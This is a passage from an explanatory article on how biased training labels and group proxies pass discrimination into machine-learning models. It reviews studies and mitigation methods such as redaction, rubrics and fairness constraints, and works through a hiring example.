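| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
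| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the women from Adult deletes about a quarter of the training data but barely changes the gap. Only 11% of the women in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so flipping the labels of a fifth of these high earners alters fewer than one label in a hundred, yet it raises the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped the labels of all the high-earning women, the model recognised only 5% of them.

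Removing every woman also raises the gap to 0.21, so representation matters here, but keeping a fifth of the women was enough to avoid most of the damage. This is probably because education, occupation and similar facts predict income in roughly the same way for both sexes, so a model can use men's records to learn much of what predicts women's income.

The chest X-rays show a similar pattern. Removing all the women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while flipping a fifth of their positive labels raised it to 0.09. When all their positive labels were flipped, the model recognised only 3% of women's positive cases.

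The main limit of these experiments is that Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct. They measured the effect of the bias they added, but any bias already in the labels is also in their test data. This matters most for Compas, since they note that policing patterns bias American crime data against Black people. The experiments also can't show how much label bias a typical real dataset contains.

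### Where the harm falls

After Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the positive labels, the four largest gaps were in the four cases with the strongest proxies for group membership. When the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, a model can apply one group's false labels to that group alone.

Compas has weak proxies, and the gap between the two groups hardly moved, but the flipped labels still made the model much worse for both. A positive label in this dataset means that a defendant did not reoffend. When every positive label in the African-American group was flipped, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% in that group and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The support vector classifier identified almost none in either group, which satisfies equal opportunity because that criterion only requires the two shares to be equal.

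The same thing can happen in hiring. If the files don't reveal which group an applicant belongs to, the model trained on the prejudiced record gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.65. If the company then tries to improve representation by adding files on 4,000 more B applicants assessed by the same managers, the average hiring rate among qualified applicants drops to 0.48, so a model with a cutoff of 0.5 rejects everyone. If the company had instead deleted all its B files, the model would have given every qualified applicant a score of 0.90.

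Ceccon and colleagues looked for this effect in their data. With a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels flipped, in six of the eight cases leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it. The clearest improvement was 0.13, for marital status in the Adult dataset. Most of the other differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence that leaving the group out is better is fairly weak. They warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion, and recommend that developers with only a few well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group use those records for testing rather than training.

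A small amount of label bias can be harmless when a model can't distinguish the groups. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. They found no significant loss of accuracy where group was hard to recognise from the images, because the model could apply what it learned from the other group's correct labels. In the hiring example, a score of 0.65 is similarly harmless because, although too low, it is still above the cutoff.

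The choice of cutoff therefore matters. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. The study grouped the images by make of scanner, and a model could tell the three makes apart perfectly. For one make at a time, the study relabelled 30% of patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense.

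One make supplied 89% of the images. With correct labels, the model recognised 91.5% of the dense cases in that group. After the relabelling, it still recognised 89.8% when Stanley and colleagues set the cutoff with correct labels, but only 51.8% when they set it with labels that had the same bias. A modest set of correct labels can therefore help more than a large number of biased ones.

The smallest group supplied 2.7% of the images. When that group had the false labels, the share recognised fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, even with a correctly set cutoff. A single cutoff for everybody depends mostly on the majority.

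### Random and consistent errors in images

In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour. It learns from masks, which are outlines people have drawn. Here, label bias could mean that annotators consistently draw tighter outlines for one group.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, contrast this with random label noise. They cite a 2021 study by Eugene Vorontsov and Samuel Kadoury as evidence that segmentation models tolerate noise but are sensitive to even modest bias. Their own experiments test only the sensitivity to bias, because they add errors to one group's labels and never add random errors to everyone's.

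The main experiment used 30,000 photographs of faces, with the masks shrunk for some of the women. The model's score was the area shared by its outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered. With half of the women's masks shrunk, the model scored 5.5 percentage points lower on women than on men. The gap grew to 17 points with three-quarters of them shrunk and 21 points with all of them shrunk.

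A developer who had only the altered masks to measure against would have seen the gap fall from 11.4 to 10.0 points as the share of shrunken masks rose from half to three-quarters, even though the real gap tripled.

Parikh and colleagues also tried two training methods designed to withstand random label errors. When all the women's masks were shrunk, the gaps were 21.3 and 21.1 points, no better than with ordinary training. Their own method learns a separate drawing style for each group, then applies one group's style to everyone. It reduced the gap to 8.9 points, but somebody has to decide which group's masks are more trustworthy, and more images would not help with that decision.

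The biased masks also changed how the model represented people. As the share of shrunken masks rose from 0% to 100%, the distance between the average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Because the errors in one group's labels were consistent, distinguishing the groups more sharply helped the model predict the labels.

### Correct labels and equal measurement error

Even with unlimited data and correct labels, a model's errors can be unequal across groups. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies inputs that measure everyone with the same amount of random error.

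Suppose a company wants to predict applicants' skill from an interview score, which equals true skill plus a random error with a variance of 2. Half the applicants are in group A, where average skill is 6, and half are in group B, where it is 4. The variance of skill is 1 within each group and 2 overall, because the difference between the group averages adds 1.

Half of the variation in interview scores is therefore error, so the best straight-line prediction moves every score halfway towards the overall average of 5:

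$$\text{predicted skill} = 5 + 0.5\,(\text{score} - 5)$$

The model predicts an average of 5.5 for group A and 4.5 for group B. It underestimates A and overestimates B by half a point each, although the interviews were equally inaccurate for both groups.

If the company adds group as an input, the average error in each group becomes zero, but equally skilled applicants from different groups now get different predictions on average. The model pulls each score two-thirds of the way towards the average for the applicant's group, so an applicant whose true skill is 5 gets an average prediction of 5.67 in group A and 4.33 in group B.

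Data on more applicants would not change any of these numbers, but measuring each applicant more accurately would. If the company averaged two independent interviews per person, the error variance would halve, and the predictions of a model without group as an input would be off by a third of a point for each group instead of half a point.

Khani and Liang prove the general result for linear regression. They also added noise to three real datasets whose inputs were already imperfect. The added noise widened the gap in average error between groups with different averages, as in data on crime in American communities, but not between male and female law students, whose averages were similar. Noisy inputs can therefore cause unequal errors without any prejudice in the labels, so a company can't infer label bias from unequal errors alone.

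### When under-representation matters

Adding correctly labelled examples from a small group helps when the model needs to learn something it can't learn from the larger group's examples, such as how qualified B applicants describe their work.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave partly trained models further training on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share of the data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source.

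How differently the model already represented the two groups was a better predictor of which groups would benefit from extra examples than the usual explanations were. Groups that were rare in the first round of training did not consistently gain, and neither did groups on which the model had performed badly. Alloula and colleagues prove a limited version of this result. If the model represents people with the same label almost identically regardless of group, retraining its last layer on a different mix of groups can hardly change either group's accuracy. They also have evidence that the difference in representation causes the effect, but they describe it as preliminary.

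This makes label quality especially important for groups that differ from the majority. A model that separates the groups may need examples from each, but it can also limit the effect of false labels to the group that has them. Collecting more data from such a group can therefore have the largest effect, which is helpful if the labels are right and harmful if they are biased.

Developers often run out of data from their own setting and have to use data from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. For one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded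 as "other".

Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve the model's accuracy for that group, and neither did choosing hospitals whose patients from that group were most similar. Accuracy tracked the difference between how often the model predicted a positive outcome for a group and how often that outcome occurred. For minority groups, accuracy tended to rise when the added data narrowed this difference and fall when they widened it. A company that borrowed another employer's files would face the same problem, since the files would reflect that employer's hiring rates.

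## Does removing the protected attribute stop the model from learning bias?

Deleting the column that records each applicant's group usually doesn't stop the model from learning the bias, because other inputs reveal group and a model trained to match the managers' decisions will use those instead. In the hiring example, deleting the column would be enough if nothing else in the files revealed group, because every qualified applicant would then score 0.65 and pass a cutoff of 0.5.

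### Redundant encoding

Other data can already contain a person's membership of a protected group, which the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call "redundant encoding". Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose records don't mention skin colour. The bank's model associates a certain postcode with unpaid loans, so the bank turns down applicants from there. If most residents share a racial origin, the bank ends up refusing people of that origin without having recorded it.

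Suppose the company's files list each applicant's sports club, and the type of club matches group 90% of the time. The club is unrelated to ability, and the managers ignored it. Once the company deletes the group column, the best prediction for a qualified applicant from a typical A club is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85. For one from a typical B club, it is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.45.

The average log loss for these two predictions is 0.801 bits, compared with 0.934 bits for a model with no information about group. Including the club therefore reduces the loss by 0.133 bits, 62% of the 0.214-bit reduction from including group itself. The table shows how this changes with the strength of the proxy.

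| How often the input matches group | Score if it suggests A | Score if it suggests B | Saving in log loss (bits) | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.133 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.895 | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, a proxy that matches group less than 80% of the time does no harm in this example, because even the lower score is above the cutoff. If the proxy matches 90% of the time, the model rejects everyone whose club is typical of group B. It accepts only 50 of the 500 qualified B applicants, whereas the prejudiced managers hired 200. It also rejects 50 qualified A applicants who belong to those clubs.

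Deleting the club as well might not help, because many weak proxies together can still reveal an applicant's group. If the files contain nine inputs that each match group only 70% of the time, and they are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote among them identifies the group 90% of the time. The proxy strengths measured by Ceccon and colleagues showed that inputs reveal group much better in some datasets than in others. Applications written in ordinary prose reveal a great deal about an applicant's group.

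### A formula for inherited bias

Engineers who train a model on prose usually convert each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that another model computes to represent the text. No single number has an obvious meaning, so they can't remove gender by finding the right number and deleting it.

Isley and colleagues worked out how much label bias a model picks up from inputs like these. As in the audits of language models, they make a male and a female version of each application, and they measure bias as the average difference between the model's scores for the two. Their formula is

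$$\text{bias}(\nu) = \text{bias}(\mu) + \big(E[B \mid m] - E[B \mid f]\big)\times E\big[\pi(x_m) - \pi(x_f)\big]$$

Here *ν* is the best possible model of the biased label, and *μ* is the best possible model of the true outcome from the same inputs. *B* is the error in the label. The first bracket is the label gap, which is the difference between the average error for men and for women. *π* is the probability that an applicant is a man given only the inputs, and *x_m* and *x_f* are the two versions of an application. The last term measures how much the inputs reveal about gender.

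The best prediction of a true score plus an error is the best prediction of the score plus the best prediction of the error. If the error depends only on gender, the best prediction of it is the men's average error weighted by *π* plus the women's weighted by 1 − *π*. Switching from the female to the male version raises *π*, which raises the predicted error by the increase in *π* times the full label gap.

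The sports club example gives the same result. Among qualified applicants, the managers' decisions understate the truth by an average of 0.1 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so the label gap is 0.5. Changing the club from a typical B club to a typical A club raises the probability that the applicant is in group A from 0.1 to 0.9, an increase of 0.8. The baseline bias is zero, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is the difference between 0.85 and 0.45.

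According to the formula, the company can reduce the bias by correcting the labels or by using inputs that reveal less about an applicant's group. The formula assumes that the error in the label is unrelated to the rest of the application once the group is known. That assumption would fail if managers held career breaks against women but not against men.

### Adding bias to 1,112 applications

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy for 2025–2026. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most applicants got between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then corrupted them by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting an average of *b* points from women's. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5, so the label gap was as large as 5 points.

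The researchers embedded each applicant's résumé, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters, left out gender and other explicit demographic details, and trained a linear model to predict the corrupted scores. They then simulated a round of admissions in which the programme admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score.

A model could predict gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6%. This means if we pick a man and a woman at random, the model will correctly identify the man 99.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

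Switching an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. The baseline bias was −0.64 points, slightly favouring the female version. At the largest setting, the formula predicts a bias of −0.64 + 5 × 0.91 = 3.9 points in favour of men. The measured bias closely matched the predictions. Women's share of the admitted class fell to almost zero. The class's average true score also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

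Five points is a huge gap on a scale where most applicants are within seven points of each other, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much bias a real admissions office would pass on. However, the way the bias spreads seems robust, since the results were similar with two other kinds of model and with a different embedding. That embedding's AUC was only slightly lower, at 98.2%, but switching the gender of an application changed the estimated probability by 0.67 instead of 0.91. It would pass on about a quarter less of the added bias, according to the formula. AUC is therefore only a rough guide to how much bias a model will inherit.

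The baseline bias appeared even though the model learned from the officers' original scores. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed some qualifications on which women in this pool did better, so the model used gender as a stand-in for them. When they gave the model more information about applicants' academic records, the bias nearly disappeared. A model can therefore treat men and women differently even if the labels are fair.

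### Amazon's recruiting tool

The same ambiguity affects the most famous case of a biased hiring model. In 2014, Amazon set up a team to build programs that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

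By 2015, Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool's ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

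Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but the models could still have discriminated through the tens of thousands of other terms available. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

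People usually blame the labels. If Amazon had undervalued women in the past, "women's" would predict a worse outcome, and the models would learn to penalise it. Isley and colleagues point out that missing inputs could have had the same effect. For a linear model, they show that

$$\text{bias} = \sum_j s_j\,\alpha_j$$

where *s_j* is how much input *j* changes on average between the female and male versions of an application, and *α_j* is the model's weight on it. The weight on "women's" can be negative even if every label is correct. Suppose that some kind of experience mattered for the job, that it was more common among the men who had applied, and that none of the 50,000 terms captured it. The word would then carry information about the missing experience. This is the skills-gap world again, in which group predicts the outcome because the files leave out something the managers knew.

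Dastin doesn't specify what outcome the models learned to predict, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If the models scored how closely a résumé resembled those of past applicants, the male majority alone could have produced the penalty. The sources did say that the models gave little weight to common programming skills and often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. This suggests that the models captured ability poorly, which fits the missing-inputs explanation, although a bad label could also be responsible. Better inputs would reduce the penalty if missing inputs caused it, but not if a bad label did.

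### Redaction

Amazon's edits were a crude form of redaction, which means removing signs of an applicant's group from an application before the model reads it. Isley and colleagues did this much more thoroughly. They had a language model replace names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", and neutralise references to titles, family roles and organisations such as sororities. A second language model checked the results.

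Models could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%, so a model can still score women lower based on whatever subtler cues remain. The study's measure of bias can't detect this, because the male and female versions of an application become identical after redaction, which makes the measured bias zero by construction.

Some of these cues may come from software. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had five language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, combining each profile with 40 different names. They then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form, so that *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*. A simple classifier could still reliably identify the résumés written under women's names. The profiles were the same for both sexes, so the difference came from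 the models' choice of formally neutral synonyms. The difference between Turkish and German names left a much weaker trace.

Evidence from human writing is less consistent. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) removed explicit signs of gender from 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency. They report that models could still identify the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy, and that words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were typical of letters for women. But 69% of the letters were about men, so answering "male" every time would have been at least as accurate. AUC avoids this problem because it is calculated from pairs of one man and one woman, so the proportion of men doesn't affect it.

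### Hiding gender inside the model

Another approach, orthogonalisation, leaves the text unchanged but adjusts its embedding, the numbers computed from it, to remove information about group. If this worked perfectly, no decision based on the embedding could depend on group, so both groups would have the same acceptance rate.

That is a good result if the groups are equally qualified, as in the hiring example. But suppose 600 of the 1,000 B applicants were qualified and 400 of the 1,000 A applicants were. A company with 1,000 places would have to accept 500 from each group, so it would take at least 100 unqualified applicants from group A and turn away at least 100 qualified applicants from group B. Orthogonalisation therefore relies on an assumption about the true outcome, much like the one Blum and Stangl made. In the admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues used a version that made each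 input uncorrelated with gender. The admitted class scored lower than it did with their preferred method, and moderate bias remained.

A related technique, adversarial training, adds a second part to the model that predicts gender from the model's internal representation. Training then adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail while keeping the main predictions accurate. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared this with redaction on 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has a fair score and a score biased against women. They trained models only on the biased scores, using nine embeddings, and counted how many of the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores appeared in each model's top 100.

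The table averages their results over the nine embeddings.

| Text and training | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, ordinary training | 93% | 40% |
| Original text, adversarial training | 91% | 61% |
| Redacted text, ordinary training | 82% | 66% |
| Redacted text, adversarial training | 88% | 69% |

Redaction narrowed the gap more than adversarial training did for eight of the nine embeddings, even though models could still predict gender from the redacted text with 75–80% accuracy. Combining the two methods identified more of the best candidates overall, but it widened the gap for four embeddings and narrowed it for five. The CVs are artificial, and real ones probably contain more varied clues to gender, so redaction may work less well outside this dataset.

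### Averaging over both versions

Marginalisation keeps the group signals but cancels their effect. The model scores a male and a female version of each application, and the company uses an average of the two scores. In the sports-club example, weighting the two scores equally gives every qualified applicant (0.85 + 0.45)/2 = 0.65, whichever club they belong to.

Like redaction, marginalisation removes only the signals that somebody thought to change. In the admissions experiment, it also took away credit that women had earned. The model trained on the original scores slightly preferred the female versions, apparently because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings had missed. Marginalisation removed that preference without adding the missing qualifications.

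Isley and colleagues checked the officers' scores, and the results support this reading. After accounting for the qualifications the officers looked for, they found that men scored only 0.17 points higher than women, which was not statistically significant. The officers do not seem to have favoured women, so there was no preference to correct. Marginalisation generally did better than redaction and orthogonalisation, but it admitted a weaker class than the fourth method, with substantially fewer women.

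### Starting from a rubric

The fourth method starts with no inputs and adds only those that experts consider relevant. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, such as grades in particular courses, and the rest came from letters, essays and résumés. A language model read each application and filled in the values, which the prediction model used instead of the embeddings.

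The rubric contained little information about gender (AUC 61.7%), and the measured bias stayed close to zero however much bias the researchers added to the labels. At every level of added bias, the rubric models admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Those classes also had high earlier grades and standardised test scores, though not always the highest.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the admissions office that gave the "true" scores also helped to write the rubric, so it includes what those officers reward. A second test partly answers this objection. The researchers replaced the officers' scores with students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses, corrupted the grades in the same way, and again found that the rubric models picked better students than the embedding models did. This test could include only people who had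 enrolled.

A rubric has a more basic limit, which Isley and colleagues acknowledge. It determines which inputs the model uses, but the biased labels still determine how much each one counts. If women do more public service, for example, labels that undervalue women will lead the model to undervalue public service. In the hiring example, suppose the input that matches group 90% of the time is fluency in a second language instead of a sports club. The job requires some fluency, and fluency is more common in group B. A rubric would have to include it, and the model would score applicants lower for it.

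The researchers changed the corrupted scores to reward applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models again showed almost no bias when an application's gender was switched, and also admitted more women than the embedding models. But as the reward grew, the quality of the rubric models' admitted classes fell, eventually below that of the embedding models' classes. Comparing only male and female versions of the same application would not have revealed this decline.

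### When an extra input makes predictions worse

People who build predictive models often use every input they can get, which researchers call the "kitchen sink" approach. They reason that useful inputs improve the predictions and that the model will ignore useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this approach can fail when the recorded label differs systematically from the true outcome.

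Let *Y\** be the true outcome, *p_X* the best prediction of the recorded label from inputs *X*, and *p_XW* the best prediction after adding another input, *W*. Their theorem says that

$$E[(p_{XW}-Y^*)^2] - E[(p_X-Y^*)^2] = G - 2\,E[\text{Cov}(p_{XW},Y^* \mid X)]$$

*G* is how much the new input reduces the squared loss on the recorded label, so it is never negative. The covariance measures whether the input moves predictions toward the true outcome among people who are otherwise alike. If it doesn't, the squared loss on the true outcome rises by *G*.

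This happens in the hiring example. All qualified applicants have the same true outcome, 1, so the covariance among them is zero.

| What the model knows about group | Squared loss on "hired" | Squared error on "qualified" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2275 | 0.1225 |
| An input that matches it 90% of the time | 0.1875 | 0.1625 |
| Group itself | 0.1650 | 0.1850 |

Both columns cover qualified applicants only. Each improvement in the first column is matched exactly by a decline in the second. A company that tested its models the usual way, on old files it had set aside, would see only the first column and choose the worst model.

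Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a simpler rule for predictions that depend linearly on the new input. The company should leave the input out if, among people with the same other inputs, it correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their main example is neighbourhood in a model that predicts arrests. Suppose two people have been arrested equally often, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but living there raises their predicted chance of another arrest.

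Nobody had data on actual offending, so the researchers simulated it for 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. When they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same record, a model that used only age and past arrests beat one that also used location. When they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, adding location improved the model. The data couldn't show which assumption was right.

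Health care provides better evidence, because one dataset includes both future medical costs, which are a biased label, and a measure of actual illness. Researchers trained two models to predict costs, one on 150 inputs and the other on 128, leaving out demographic details and past spending. The model with fewer inputs found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the care programme had. The public version of this dataset is synthetic, although it was designed to resemble the real records.

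These results qualify an older argument against removing proxies. Barocas and Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, warned that withholding proxies often removes information relevant to the decision, so that making a model fairer has to make it less accurate. The worry is reasonable if the labels are correct or contain only independent random errors, because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues confirm that more inputs generally help in those cases. But if the labels reflect managers' prejudice, some of the accuracy the company loses is accuracy at predicting that prejudice.

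The admissions experiment fits this theory. Isley and colleagues also trained a model on both the embeddings and the rubric. It predicted the corrupted scores better than the rubric alone did, but it predicted the true scores worse.

### Measuring one proxy at a time

Lenders and other regulated companies often check their inputs one by one and drop any that are too closely tied to a protected group, but it is difficult to decide what counts as too close. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) proposes a test of an input's "proxy capacity", the extent to which it reveals group membership. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

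The test divides an input's values into ranges and finds the one in which the protected group makes up the largest share of people. It flags the input if that share reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where *π* is now the group's share of everyone in the data, and *B* is the strength of evidence that the company requires. With *B* = 19, an input is a proxy if some range of its values makes the odds of belonging to the group 19 times as high. A fixed threshold of 95% would be equivalent for a group that makes up half the population, but for a group that makes up 3%, it would require evidence about 32 times as strong.

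Checking a feature's most revealing range of values also catches proxies that averages miss. In a standard census dataset, mutual information, the usual measure, ranked being from the United States as more strongly linked to the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than being from China or India. The ranking is correct, because being from the United States makes membership much less likely and applies to a very large number of people, but it doesn't help find values that identify the group. Sharma's test flagged China and India instead.

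The result depends heavily on *B*, which the company chooses. The sports club would pass at *B* = 19, because the threshold is then 95% and group A makes up only 90% of the members of typical A clubs. Yet the club gives the model 62% of the information it would get from knowing a person's group. The club would fail only if the company set *B* at 9 or lower.

Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged input instead of deleting it. A second model uses the other inputs to learn a correction for each person, so that the flagged input reveals less about the protected attribute but changes as little as possible. In Californian census data, education was a proxy for being recorded as "some other race". People in this group made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjustment reduced the group's highest share in any range of education values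 to 24% and kept 89% of the accuracy that education had added to a model of income. A stronger version reduced that share to 14% and kept about half of the added accuracy.

That accuracy is measured against the recorded label, so if a company's records are prejudiced, the adjustment could preserve some of that prejudice. The test also checks only one input at a time, as Sharma acknowledges. The nine weak inputs from earlier would each pass even at *B* = 3, although together they identify an applicant's group 90% of the time.

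## Can the training objective be changed to correct for biased labels?

The training objective can be changed to correct for biased labels if somebody knows enough about the bias. The company can keep all its inputs and records and change only the objective. It can require equal treatment of the groups, give some records more weight than others, or rewrite the loss to allow for the managers' errors. Each of these methods can make the model in the hiring example accept every qualified applicant and nobody else, but each relies on assumptions about the managers that the company can't confirm from its records.

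### A price on unequal treatment

Write *R(f)* for the share of applicants on whom model *f* disagrees with the records, and *Δ(f)* for the gap between the groups that the company wants to close. For equal opportunity, measured on the records, *Δ* is the model's acceptance rate among the A applicants whom the managers hired, minus the same rate for group B. The company then puts a price, *λ*, on the gap and looks for the model that minimises

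$$R(f) + \lambda\,\Delta(f)$$

Mathematicians call this expression a Lagrangian. The company is using a penalty if it chooses *λ* directly, and imposing a constraint if it adjusts *λ* until the gap falls within some tolerance.

With *λ* at zero, as in ordinary training, the model accepts only the 500 qualified A applicants, and *R* is 250/2,000 = 0.125. The gap is 1 because the model accepts everyone the managers hired from group A and nobody they hired from group B. A model that accepts all 1,000 qualified applicants differs from the records on 350 applicants (*R* = 0.175), but its gap is 0. This second model has the lower total when *λ* is above 0.05.

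Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, describe what the best model looks like at each price. It still accepts everyone whose score is above a cutoff, but the cutoff now depends on group. For equal opportunity, the cutoffs are

$$\text{A: } \frac{1}{2-\lambda/h_A} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{1}{2+\lambda/h_B}$$

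where *h* is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and got the job, which is 0.225 for A and 0.1 for B. Qualified applicants score 0.90 in group A and 0.40 in group B, as before.

| Price (*λ*) | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Qualified A only |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.33 | All the qualified |
| 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.24 | Qualified B only |

In the last row, the weight on the gap is too high. A gap in favour of group B counts as negative, so creating one improves the model's score on the training objective. Sharma, Koç and colleagues therefore search for the weight that brings the gap to the chosen level.

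Large models are harder to train this way. Each decision is either accept or reject, so a small change in a weight usually leaves the gap unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Engineers therefore replace the gap with a smooth approximation. According to *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, by Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum, the slope of the approximation can also be close to zero, and there may be no solution for training to converge to.

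### Choosing the criterion

The company can't tell from its records whether to impose a constraint, because every model has the same *R* and the same *Δ* in both the prejudice world and the skills-gap world described earlier. With the equal-opportunity constraint, the company accepts all 1,000 people with strong files. They can all do the job in the prejudice world, but 350 of them can't in the skills-gap world, including 300 from group B. Leaving *λ* at zero is also risky, since in the prejudice world the company would turn away 500 capable people.

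Even if the company knows it is in the prejudice world, it still has to pick the right criterion. The table compares the most accurate models that each criterion allows when it is checked against the records during training.

| Objective | Accepted | Agrees with records | Agrees with true qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 500 qualified A | 87.5% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | All 1,000 qualified | 82.5% | 100% |
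| Demographic parity | All 1,000 qualified | 82.5% | 100% |
| Equalised odds | All 1,000 qualified and about 156 unqualified A | 74.7% | 92.2% |

Equalised odds rules out the correct model. That model accepts 50 of the 550 A applicants whom the managers rejected (9.1%) and 300 of the 800 B applicants they rejected (37.5%). These look like unequal false-positive rates, although all 350 people are qualified. The way to equalise the rates that adds the fewest errors is to accept unqualified A applicants at random until group A's rate also reaches 37.5%.

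Demographic parity allows the correct model only because the groups are equally qualified, an assumption that orthogonalisation also relied on. If only 300 of the 1,000 B applicants were qualified and the managers again hired 40% of those 300, demographic parity would make the model reject 200 qualified A applicants. Equal opportunity would still lead to the correct model, because that model accepts everyone the managers hired in either group.

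### When equal opportunity recovers the right model

Blum and Stangl prove a general version of this result. In their setting, the best possible model accepts the same share of each group. True outcomes differ from its predictions at random, at a rate *η* that is also the same in both groups. Group A's labels are correct. In group B, each positive label turns negative with probability *ν*, whatever else is true of the person. If *r* is group B's share of the population, one condition for recovery is

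$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big) > 0$$

The condition holds if, with the two groups pooled, more of the people whom the best model would accept have positive labels than negative ones. A matching condition requires more negative labels than positive ones among the people whom the best model would reject. If both conditions hold and data is unlimited, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records is also the best model for the true outcomes.

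The hiring example doesn't quite fit, because the managers never hired anyone unqualified, so the random errors go only one way. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extends the result to error rates that vary from person to person. If the managers' rejection of 10% of qualified A applicants was ordinary bad luck, *η* is at most 0.1. If group B has the same bad luck plus prejudice, *ν* is 5/9, since 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4. The left side of the condition is then 0.3, which is the 650 hires minus the 350 rejections, divided by the 1,000 qualified applicants.

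The condition fails in the example if group B makes up more than 80% of applicants. Rejecting everybody is then the way to treat the groups equally with the least error, so a constrained model rejects everybody. Sharma and Deshpande show that, when the random errors are equally common for everyone, recovery happens only if both conditions hold. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and *η* is below one third, equal opportunity recovers the best model for any *ν* below 1. This holds even when many of group B's files are missing, provided they went missing at random among people with the same true outcome.

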